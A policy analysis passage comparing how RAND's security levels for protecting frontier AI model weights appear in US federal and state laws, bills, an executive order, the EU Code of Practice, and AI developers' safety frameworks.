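The House bill probably drew on RAND's work. RAND's study of how to protect AI models from states was the best known, and it concluded that SL5 would probably require the national security community's help. The bill would have directed the NSA to identify which "levels of security" need the government's help and what that help would involve, including a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment. It also covered theft through insiders and side-channel attacks, which RAND had analysed. But the bill does not name RAND or number the levels, and "levels of security" is an ordinary phrase.

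Even the House bill would not have made any security level compulsory, since it stated that its clause on the levels did not authorise any regulation. Its value would have been in letting developers learn from the NSA how much security they could achieve alone and when they would need government help, for example with vetting staff.

Section 6601 requires the NSA to identify vulnerabilities, the parts of AI development that would most help a foreign state, and strategies for defence. It must publish guidance, but may share it in classified form. The NSA is free to use RAND's levels in that guidance. But guidance aimed only at state adversaries does not cover which models need that much protection, or how to protect a model that only criminals are likely to steal.

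### A top tier for defence contractors

Section 1513 of the same defence act, the FY2026 NDAA (2025), could bind AI companies through their contracts. It requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI that the department acquires, and then to change procurement rules so that contractors must follow it. The framework covers source code, training data and algorithms as well as model weights.

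One paragraph is headed "Security levels" but contains no numbered scale. The framework must prioritize the highly capable systems that most interest attackers. Its strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to" that of national security systems, the government's term for systems used in intelligence, military command and related work.

Congress thus defined the top tier by comparison with existing systems rather than by a class of attacker. A contractor can look up the rules for those systems, but the rules vary, and Congress did not specify which to match. The top tier might therefore end up near SL4 or SL5, or well below both.

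The department must draw on NIST's Special Publication 800 series, which includes the SP 800-53 catalogue, and build on its own Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. That scheme for contractors has three levels, which are separate from RAND's, so a company certified at Level 3 has not necessarily reached SL3.

Congress also told the department to weigh the benefits of security against any resulting slowdown in AI development. The new rules affect only companies that sell to the Pentagon. A company that sells it access to a model may have to protect the model's weights, because the definition of covered technology includes the components of an acquired system. The department had to update Congress on the framework by mid-June 2026.

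A neighbouring provision, Section 1512 of the FY2026 NDAA (2025), gave the department 180 days to write a cybersecurity policy for AI and set a deadline of 31 August 2026 for a report on threats and defences.

### State laws make companies keep their own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law does not mention RAND, set a security level or specify how capable the attackers might be. Companies may withhold details to protect their trade secrets or security.

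California's law requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promises SL3 for a dangerous model, the state can enforce that promise, but it has much less to enforce if the company promises only "industry-leading security." The law therefore makes RAND levels enforceable once companies voluntarily commit to them, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises.

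New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 called for protection against unauthorised access, including by "sophisticated actors", but did not define the term. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish frameworks, and it sets no RAND level.

Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. There is no evidence that it sets a level for weight security. Audits could make specific security promises more valuable, because an auditor can check a company's defences against the measures in RAND's SL3 benchmark but can hardly check them against a promise of "strong" security.

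### Federal action in 2026

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), concerns models that are unusually good at hacking. The NSA uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that an August framework set up the review process.

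The order requires cybersecurity and insider-risk protections for models that developers share with the government. It sets no standard for how developers protect their own copies, and does not mention RAND or any security level. This is a missed opportunity, because once the NSA has found that a model is a powerful hacking tool, the NSA has a strong reason to ask whether a foreign agency could steal that model. The order also rules out using this section of it to create mandatory licensing, but a security standard for weights does not have to involve a licence.

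Also in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought its release so soon after the Illinois legislature had acted was probably no coincidence. The draft's clause on weights closely resembles California's. Developers would have to publish how they secure "nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", and could face fines of up to $1 million per day of violation. The draft also calls for a report on the security of weights and data centres. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would examine how weights are protected.

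In July, the same two representatives and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the House referred to committee as H.R. 9925. It keeps the clause on weights and adds a way for the federal government to strengthen it. Within 180 days of enactment, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, and these would have to address weight security.

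This is the most likely way for a RAND level to enter binding US law, but it might not happen. The bill requires a framework to include "information relating to" how the developer secures its weights. The Under Secretary could clearly require a company to state which attackers it aims to stop. Requiring every company to stop criminal syndicates would be more contentious, because a developer could argue that the bill lets officials regulate what a framework contains but not how good the security must be.

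RAND's lists could also come into use through the bill's rules on outside assessment. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need an assessment from a licensed verification organisation. Each organisation would propose its own benchmarks and methods for the Under Secretary's approval, and could choose RAND's lists.

The bill would also treat any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident". California's definition covers such access only if it results in death or injury, so a spy's theft of weights that caused neither would not qualify. Another bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4656, counts the theft of weights from certain defence contractors as an incident. These definitions could help officials learn which attackers succeed, but they don't specify which attackers a company must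 keep out.

### Two plans for reaching SL5

Nevo proposed a national programme to make SL5 possible within two to three years. The White House would coordinate it, and agencies would work on secure hardware, software, staff vetting and facilities. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with the Defense and Energy Departments, would study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible. The government would then fund small pilot sites that run finished models but don't do their main training, before building full-scale facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. Every quarter, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would test strategically important AI systems by attacking them with unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and deception, because commercial testers cannot reproduce a state's methods.

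Nevo argued that the country should develop these tools before deciding whether to use them. Developing them early need not slow AI development, and waiting until a model is strategically vital would leave it exposed for years. But someone would still have to require or pay for the tools' use because, as Nevo also said, a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is more technical. It is a preliminary draft, dated March 2026, from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It attributes the term SL5 to RAND and describes the attackers as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion.

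The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare. Developers would keep model weights in "enclaves" inside a network with no outside connections. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave, even if the other defences failed. Staff would have to move larger amounts of data on encrypted physical media, which might make it impractical to train one model across several distant data centres.

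Chips are another obstacle. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for some protections, and that commercial designs do not account for physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, which supports Nevo's case for starting early.

No agency was known to have adopted either plan by early December 2026. Government representatives advised the SL5 Task Force, and a former NSA cybersecurity director is among those it thanks, but this does not amount to official endorsement. The Action Plan's standards for high-security data centres would serve some of the same purposes as Nevo's programme, but only for government use.

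Congress may act on a smaller part of the agenda. In August 2026, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) described a three-year NSA pilot for sharing threat intelligence with frontier AI developers. The committee also favoured faster security clearances for leading AI companies and researchers. Nevo had recommended both. However, governments commonly share threat intelligence with important industries, so the overlap does not show that senators took the idea from him.

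### Control catalogues and classes of attacker

US officials rely on NIST's catalogues of security controls partly because federal law already requires agencies to follow NIST's security standards. Agencies know how to write these controls into contracts, and auditors know how to check them. Thiergart and colleagues based the SL5 Standard on one of these catalogues, SP 800-53, for similar reasons. Organisations with high security needs already use it, and companies that follow it can see exactly what SL5 would add.

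The NIST catalogue's low, moderate and high baselines depend on how much harm a breach would cause, while RAND's levels depend on who the attacker is. A company could therefore correctly classify its model weights as highly sensitive and adopt hundreds of controls without deciding whether those controls should stop a ransomware gang or a foreign intelligence agency.

Suppose a regulator requires two employees to approve every copy of a model's weights. An inspector can confirm that the company has this rule, and it should stop a single bribed engineer. But an intelligence agency that has taken over the approval software could forge both approvals, and the company would still pass the inspection. If the regulator had also named the attackers the company must defend against, the inspector would have a reason to ask who could tamper with the software.

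A rule based only on attackers' capabilities would be hard to enforce, partly because officials' knowledge of what a foreign agency can do may come only from secret intelligence, which they may be unable to show the company. The standard can also rise as AI tools make attackers stronger. That is good for security, but companies could fairly ask for notice before officials penalise them for defences that were adequate a year earlier.

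The SL5 Standard combines the two approaches by defining its goal as a class of attacker and using a catalogue for its measures. But a company may be unable to meet that goal alone. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be thorough enough to protect against a top-priority state operation, or whether companies would need government help or new legal powers.

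## What developers' safety frameworks say about RAND's levels, version by version

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. The company wrote that the framework's security measures drew on a then-unpublished RAND report. This was 15 months before the EU's drafters wrote SL3 into the Code.

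Few other companies have followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes twelve frameworks in force in December 2025. All but one, from the South Korean internet company Naver, cover the security of model weights. In METR's excerpts on security, only Google DeepMind and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, name RAND. Anthropic named RAND again in February 2026, when it recommended SL4 to the whole industry without promising to reach it alone.

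### The versions in order

The table shows which versions came before the Code's second draft, the first EU draft to name SL3. "No" means that METR's excerpts on security don't mention RAND, though the rest of the company's framework may. For companies other than Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the table gives the wording in force in December 2025, which may have changed since.

| Date | Framework | Names RAND on security? | Level or attacker | Commitment or recommendation |
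|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Yes, a forthcoming report | Non-state attackers; theft must be costly for states | Commitment |
| July 2024 | Magic | Yes, the 2024 report | Non-state attackers, "eventually" states | Commitment, once its models show dangerous skills |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Not in its main standard | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees; untargeted state attacks | Commitment |
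| **19 Dec 2024** | **Code's second draft** | **Yes** | **SL3** | |
| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Yes | SL2 at several thresholds, higher at others | Recommendation |
| Feb 2025 | Meta | No | None | Commitment to limit access |
| Feb 2025 | Microsoft | No | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | Commitment for high-risk models |
| Feb 2025 | Amazon | No | None | Commitment to unspecified "Security Measures" |
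| Feb 2025 | G42 | No | Its own levels 1 to 4 | Targets for each level |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Not in its main standard | As in 2.0 | Commitment |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | No | None; six groups of practices | Commitment for "High" models |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Not in its main standard | As in 2.0, without sophisticated insiders | Commitment |
| Aug 2025 | xAI | No | A "motivated non-state actor" | Claim that its security already suffices |
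| Sept 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Yes | Levels 2, 3 and 4 | Recommendation |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Yes | About SL4 at two thresholds | Recommendation to the industry |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Yes | The same | The same |

### Anthropic's first policy and the unpublished report

Anthropic (2023) sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on American rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and is separate from RAND's SL3.

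ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and called for security against opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive on their own. For these models, Anthropic promised security that would make non-state attackers "unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and would make theft expensive even for states. It also promised to pause training if its models became too capable for the security in place.

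Anthropic credited the forthcoming RAND report in an appendix that summarised the ASL-3 security measures. Several of the measures resemble those RAND later listed for SL3. Staff would use the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, sensitive actions would need more than one person, and a dedicated team of testers would have access to designs and code so it could look for insider threats.

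Anthropic also promised that, once RAND's report was out, it would publish a fuller list of the ASL-3 measures it had implemented. RAND published the report in May 2024, but by October the list had not appeared. For that month, Anthropic's update log (2026) instead contains a detailed but "non-binding" description of measures the company planned. These include requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights, monitoring the staff who have that access, and planting decoys such as fake model weights to expose intruders. The first two are SL3 measures that the EU's Appendix 4 lacks.

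### From measures to attackers

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024, two months before the Code's second draft. It replaced the earlier summary of ASL-3 measures with the goal of being highly protected against most attackers who try to steal the weights. The EU's drafters made a similar change five months later, when they replaced the SL3 benchmark with the SL3 goal.

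The ASL-3 standard in version 2.0 does not name RAND, but it covers much the same attackers as SL3: criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. It also covers state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

Some of the wording and numbers are also close to RAND's. Anthropic defined ASL-2 security as a system that "can likely thwart" most opportunistic attackers. RAND uses the same phrase for SL1 to SL4, so one probably borrowed it from the other. Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require roughly 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. RAND's SL3 benchmark has a security team of at least 5% of staff, though this similarity could easily be a coincidence.

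Version 2.0 defined the attackers Anthropic had to stop more precisely than the 2023 policy, but required less protection against states. The 2023 policy had promised to make theft expensive for any state. Version 2.0 did not require protection against state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or against about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic expected to require stronger protection against theft by states for models that could automate AI research. In version 2.1, of March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes and explained more fully when it would need safeguards beyond ASL-3.

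### The exclusion of sophisticated insiders

Version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, changed a footnote about insiders. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government, from the threats ASL-3 had to protect against. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4.

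Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The weapons risk it was worried about involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a way around the model's safeguards than through theft. It also thought few employees would be capable of stealing the weights.

The change was small on paper, but it meant that ASL-3 no longer covered every attacker SL3 is meant to stop. A skilled engineer who decides to sell the weights is an SL3 attacker whether or not a government is involved, and after May 2025 Anthropic could meet ASL-3 without being able to stop that engineer. The EU's third draft, then two months old, still had SL3 as its minimum.

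### SL4 as a recommendation to the industry

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was a complete rewrite. It separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for all leading developers, which Anthropic said it could not promise to follow unilaterally. The policy mentions RAND only in those recommendations.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation on weights for the industry |
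|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help expert teams make new and far more destructive ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more uses of AI | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers | The same, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

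The first row recommends protection against opportunistic thieves, the attackers in RAND's SL2. This is surprisingly modest compared with Anthropic's own plans, since it had required ASL-3 for this capability from 2024 and still intended to maintain it. For the more dangerous capabilities in the other two rows, Anthropic recommended more to the industry than it was willing to promise to do itself.

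The SL4 recommendation is also conditional, because Anthropic says the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies or states that joined such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights.

In the third row, Anthropic says a developer should show that even teams backed by "top-tier states" would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. A model that could automate AI research would be an obvious priority for such a state, and RAND's level for top-priority state operations is SL5. Either Anthropic expects states to make less than their best effort, or "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is too low for its goal.

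The policy does include some conditional promises. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument, along the lines of its recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments of this kind, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction. SL4 could therefore become part of a commitment, but only in circumstances that Anthropic says it will often lack the information to recognise.

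This clearly softens the previous policy, in which Anthropic promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. That is a fair defence, but the rewrite leaves outsiders with less to hold the company to. Anthropic also says it handles the specific requirements of laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so California may not be able to enforce the RAND wording in this policy.

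The SL4 wording has not changed since, but Anthropic has changed when it applies. In version 3.0, the threshold for new weapons concerned damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, it has included weapons with consequences comparable to the pandemic's, but it now also requires that the model be able to replace world-leading specialists whose expertise is otherwise the main obstacle. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, also revised the threshold for automated research. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December.

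### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, about two weeks before RAND's report, used its own security scale, numbered from 0 to 4. Version 2.0, published in February 2025, adopted RAND's levels and recommended security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" at several capability thresholds. Google DeepMind explained that it was referring to the goals of RAND's levels, not their benchmarks.

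That version came out seven weeks after the EU's second draft and five weeks before the third. Anthropic had already replaced its list of measures with a goal the previous October. Within about five months, two companies and the EU's drafters had all specified which attackers to defend against without prescribing how.

Google DeepMind kept this approach in version 3.0, of September 2025. According to METR, its security levels there indicate "goals/principles in line with the RAND framework", and it expects the concrete measures needed for each level to "evolve substantially". It recommends the following levels:

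- **Level 2** for models that could significantly help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation.
- **Level 3** for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress beyond its historical rate.
- **Level 4** for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

The company calls these levels recommended, and its support for Level 4 is especially qualified because it says this level "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". Anthropic took much the same position on Level 4 five months later. Neither company promises in these policies to reach Level 4 regardless of what its competitors do.

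Google DeepMind recommended Level 2 for its misuse thresholds, including the one for a model that helps people make biological weapons. That is one level below the minimum in the EU's second and third drafts.

### Companies that describe attackers without RAND

Magic was the only other company to name RAND in METR's excerpts. It promised measures based on the RAND report's recommendations if its models became proficient in areas such as hacking or automated AI research. The measures would make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states. Magic did not choose a level or give a date for achieving this protection against states.

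Microsoft comes closest to SL3 without mentioning it. It promises that models posing a high risk will have security "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats", the main attackers SL3 is meant to stop. It also promises several layers of defence and tests that imitate a real attempt to steal the weights. For models posing a critical risk, it says the requirements "will likely include" physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a measure RAND introduces at SL4.

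xAI says its security is already sufficient to prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. This is a stronger statement than a promise to improve, but it does not specify how skilled or well funded the thief might be, so it could refer to a lone hacker or a large ransomware gang.

G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has its own four security levels, whose numbers don't match RAND's. At its Level 2, theft by even state-sponsored groups should be highly unlikely. Such groups first appear in RAND's scale at OC4. G42's Levels 3 and 4 both call for resistance to concerted theft attempts with state support, and their descriptions are so similar that it is hard to tell what Level 4 adds.

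### Companies that describe only measures

METR's excerpts on security from the OpenAI, Meta and Amazon frameworks do not specify any class of attacker. For models that reach its "High" threshold, OpenAI requires six groups of practices, including access management, secure supply chains and auditing. It says "Critical" models will need more, and that it will update its framework before it has such a model.

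Meta would let only a small number of experts access a critical-risk model and would protect the model against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The "commercially practicable" condition allows the company's commercial interests to limit how much security a very dangerous model gets.

Amazon gives more technical detail than either, describing 256-bit encryption, hardware security tokens for staff and isolated networks for training. These measures resemble parts of a RAND benchmark, but Amazon states no security goal, so a reader cannot tell whether it thinks they would stop a criminal syndicate. Cohere, a Canadian developer, similarly lists controls against insiders and outsiders. NVIDIA promises to limit access to essential staff at first and to have "rigorous security protocols".

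The companies' frameworks differ widely on how to secure a model that could help someone with a modest scientific education make a known biological weapon. In December 2025, Microsoft's framework called for protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders, and Anthropic's for protection against most non-state attackers except sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's recommended RAND's Level 2. OpenAI's required a set of practices without specifying which attackers they should stop. The comparison is rough because the companies define the danger differently, but those differences seem too small to explain the whole gap.

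### How visible a softening is

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The scores cover far more than security, and they measure companies' written commitments rather than the protection they achieve in practice.

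The study also found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. When a company publishes no log of its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change is a sensible adjustment or a retreat.

Anthropic keeps a change log that records even a change to a footnote about insiders. This makes it unusually easy to find where Anthropic has softened its security promises, so a longer list of softened promises is not good evidence that it has weakened them more than other companies have.

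## Whether the official texts changed developers' frameworks

No developer is publicly known to have adopted or raised a RAND level because of an official text. The clearest signs of official influence are in documents other than the frameworks, such as a METR template that closely follows the EU Code and a compliance document that Anthropic wrote for California's law. Two signatories of the Code, Anthropic and Google, have had public policies that require less than the Code does on some points.

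### What influence would look like

Evidence of influence is strong if a company names an official text as the reason for a change to its framework. It is moderate if the framework uses wording specific to that text, such as the Code's "Security Goal" or "non-state external threats". It is weak if a company only adopts or raises a security level soon after a text appears, because developers revise their frameworks often and have been able to read RAND's report directly since May 2024.

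The timing of a framework update is weak evidence that the Code prompted it. Meta declined to sign the Code, but version 1.1 of its framework is dated 14 July 2025, four days after the final Code came out, according to a November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute.

The public record is also incomplete, because signatories must give their frameworks to the AI Office but need not publish them in full. A company could have given the Office a Security Goal equal to SL3 that no outsider has seen. The lack of public evidence is therefore a weaker argument that the official texts had no influence.

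### Before and after each version of the Code

| Official text | What copying it would have looked like | What developers published next |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | SL3 as a minimum, with RAND's list of measures | Google DeepMind recommended SL2 at several thresholds. Microsoft described SL3's main attackers without naming RAND. Meta and Amazon described no attackers. |
| Third draft, March 2025 | SL3 as a goal, and SL4 where states may attack | OpenAI listed practices without saying whom they should stop. Anthropic reduced the range of insiders it defended against. |
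| Final text, July 2025 | A Security Goal covering insiders and well-funded outsiders | xAI said it could stop a "motivated non-state actor". Google DeepMind kept Level 2 for its misuse thresholds. |

Google DeepMind probably took the security scale in version 2.0 of its framework directly from RAND rather than from the Code's second draft. This case looks the most like a response to the Code because the company replaced its own scale with RAND's seven weeks after that draft. But a company copying the draft would have chosen SL3 and its benchmark, whereas Google DeepMind mostly chose SL2 and said it was referring to the levels' goals.

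Microsoft's promise to stop "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" also came a few weeks after the second draft of the Code. The draft described the outside threat as determined, well-funded non-state attackers. Microsoft's wording is closer to RAND's description of OC3, which again suggests that the company and the drafters used the same source.

xAI's phrase is the nearest thing to borrowed wording, since both the second and third drafts described the outsiders as motivated and well resourced. But xAI left out the resources, which are what distinguish a criminal syndicate from a determined amateur. Two ordinary words in common are weak evidence.

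A simpler explanation for most of the new frameworks of early 2025 is that companies had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish them, seven months before the EU's drafters mentioned SL3.

There is better evidence that regulators followed developers. In August 2024, before the first draft of the Code, METR found that all three frameworks it studied committed developers to protecting weights against increasingly sophisticated attackers as models became more dangerous. In the month the final text appeared, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's safety and security measures with companies' existing practices.

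According to a statement at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the final chapter is the product of several rounds of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. This supports the idea that companies influenced the Code, but it doesn't show that SL3 came from them. RAND could have influenced the companies and the drafters separately. Anthropic credited RAND's unpublished work in 2023, and the drafters linked directly to the 2024 report.

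### METR's template

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is the only document that lets readers trace each change to the Code into the text of a framework. METR wrote it from the viewpoint of a fictional developer and published three versions. The changelog links the April version to the third draft of the Code, the August version to the final Code, and the November version to both the Code and California's SB 53.

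| | April 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security in the summary | "at least RAND SL3 security goals" | Protection against unspecified "threat actors" | "Robust" measures |
| General rule | At least the SL3 goal | The company's own security goal; SL3 and SL4 are examples of best practice | At least SL3 measures, plus the company's own goal |
| Models that can carry out damaging cyberattacks | SL3 | SL3 | SL3, or SL4 for models capable of long, sophisticated campaigns |
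| Models that help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons | SL3 | SL3 | SL3, confirmed by independent assurance |

Following the Code, METR removed SL3 from the general rule in its August template, but kept it for specific dangerous capabilities. METR warned that the Code did not prescribe these capability tiers or their safeguards, which were METR's own examples and still used RAND's levels. The full text makes this clear, but the summaries alone suggest that SL3 was dropped from the template entirely.

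The largest reduction in required security in August was for models that can speed up AI research. In April, METR had required "SL4+" for a model that could substantially automate such research. In August, it required SL3 "or higher" for a model that could either succeed at eight-hour machine-learning projects half the time or more than double researchers' speed.

The new threshold is probably easier to reach, so a lower security level makes some sense. METR rewrote the thresholds because the final Code requires measurable ones. However, the Code did not require METR to lower the security level, and the changelog contains no explanation for that change.

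In November, METR restored the general minimum by having its example company promise "at least RAND SL3 security mitigations" for any model at least as capable as every downloadable model. Neither the final Code nor SB 53 mentions SL3, so METR must have added it on its own initiative.

Taken literally, the November wording is even more demanding than April's, because "mitigations" suggests RAND's list of measures rather than its goal. But METR refers to SL3 "goals", "standards" and "mitigations" in different places without explaining any difference, so it may not have intended the change.

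METR gives a general reason for developers to go beyond the two official texts. The Code's first commitment requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, which METR takes to mean that developers must meet and exceed best practice. If SL3 is best practice for protecting weights, a signatory may have to meet it even though the Code dropped it. But few developers name any RAND level in their frameworks, and Google DeepMind's framework recommends SL2 for some of the most dangerous capabilities, so these frameworks are poor evidence that SL3 is best practice.

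No developer is publicly known to have used the template, but one could have done so without saying so, because METR released it into the public domain and asked for no credit. METR's *Published company policies* page calls its example frameworks "illustrative only" and says they are not recommendations. METR also says it does not believe the November version is state-of-the-art. If that is right, a signatory that copied it word for word would fall short of the Code's first commitment, which requires a state-of-the-art framework.

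METR says that the Code changed the template, which is strong evidence that it did. But there is no public evidence that the template in turn changed any developer's framework.

### Signing the Code and writing a separate document

When Anthropic announced in 2025 that it intended to sign the Code, it said that the frameworks the Code requires "build upon Anthropic’s own Responsible Scaling Policy". That policy is more than a year older than the Code's first draft, which supports the claim, though Anthropic has an interest in presenting itself as the model for regulation. Anthropic did not mention RAND in the announcement or promise to change its security.

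It does cite a change Anthropic had already made as an example of useful flexibility. In May 2025, the company revised its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers it covers. The final Code requires a Security Goal to cover insider threats, but Anthropic kept the exclusion in its public policy until it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

The Code's minimum is protection against outside attackers roughly equivalent to RAND's OC3, which corresponds to SL3. In September 2025, Google DeepMind still recommended SL2 for models that could significantly help people carry out biological or cyber attacks. If the Code had determined the wording of public frameworks, this recommendation should have been among the first to change.

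The two cases suggest that signing the Code did not lead either company to align its public policy with it. They do not show that either company broke the Code, because a provider may defend its models better than it promises in its public policy, and may make different promises to the AI Office.

Anthropic has openly separated its legal compliance from its voluntary commitments. In December 2025, it announced a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers the protection of model weights among other things and would be used for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what Anthropic considers best practice, even where this "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. The word "differs" allows the voluntary policy to require less than the law as well as more.

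Anthropic's announcement names SB 53 as the reason for its new framework, which is strong evidence that a law can make a company write one. The announcement does not mention the EU, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of EU law. It provides no evidence that either law raised a security level. Anthropic says much of the new document reflects practices it had followed for years.

In an outside evaluation of twelve companies' frameworks, Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic on version 2.2 of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy instead of its compliance framework because the older document was more comprehensive.

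Signing the Code doesn't guarantee that a developer will publish a framework. Mistral AI signed it and had promised at Seoul to publish a framework, but Stelling and colleagues listed it among six companies that had not published one. Mistral may have given the AI Office a document privately, or it may not have needed one, since only providers of models with systemic risk have duties under the safety chapter.

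### Comparing signatories with Meta

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks on the precision of their security measures. Amazon received 74%, Microsoft 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, and Meta, which did not sign the Code, 10%. Meta's lower score is what we would expect if signing improved security commitments, but xAI scored 0% despite signing the safety chapter.

The companies rank differently on how clearly they state the degree of security they want at each level of danger. Google DeepMind and Meta both scored 75%, while OpenAI scored 10% because it did not state what would count as sufficient security. Stelling and colleagues credited Meta for allowing only a small number of experts to access its most dangerous models, although such a rule does not specify which attackers the limits should stop.

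Most of these differences existed before anyone could sign the Code. Amazon and Microsoft published their frameworks in February 2025, OpenAI in April and Anthropic in May. The final Code came out in July. The scores may help explain which companies were comfortable signing, but they can't show what effect signing had. The comparison group is also very small, since only one well-known company refused.

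Stelling and colleagues were able to compare versions from before and after July 2025 for two signatories:

- **xAI** had committed in February to letting outside teams test its safeguards. In August, it said only that it "may" give vetted outside teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaced "would" with "may" in several other places.
- **Google DeepMind** used less precise capability thresholds in September than in February, was vaguer about monitoring models after release, and no longer named the internal councils that oversee its framework. It also added a provision for weighing a model's risk against that of competitors' models.

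Both frameworks became less specific after the companies had a final Code to sign. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may simplify its public promises while keeping or improving its internal practice. A company might do this because it has begun sending detailed accounts to a regulator, or because it wants fewer promises that outsiders could quote back to it. The public texts don't show which motive applied.

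### Ratings of the frameworks

Outside ratings could spread RAND's levels by rewarding companies for naming them, as the evaluation by Stelling and colleagues does. Google DeepMind was one of only two companies to score above zero for measurable security thresholds, and it received 50% because it linked RAND levels to particular capabilities. Competitors that read the scoring could see an easy way to gain points.

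However, Stelling and colleagues did not rate companies against the Code. They note that some of their criteria resemble the Code's provisions and suggest that future work could align them. Their scores measure whether a commitment is present and specific, not whether it is adequate, so a company could score well by clearly specifying a level that is too low.

G42 received the highest score for clearly stated security thresholds, 90%, but this result also needs some caution because SaferAI, the organisation behind the evaluation, had helped write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this.

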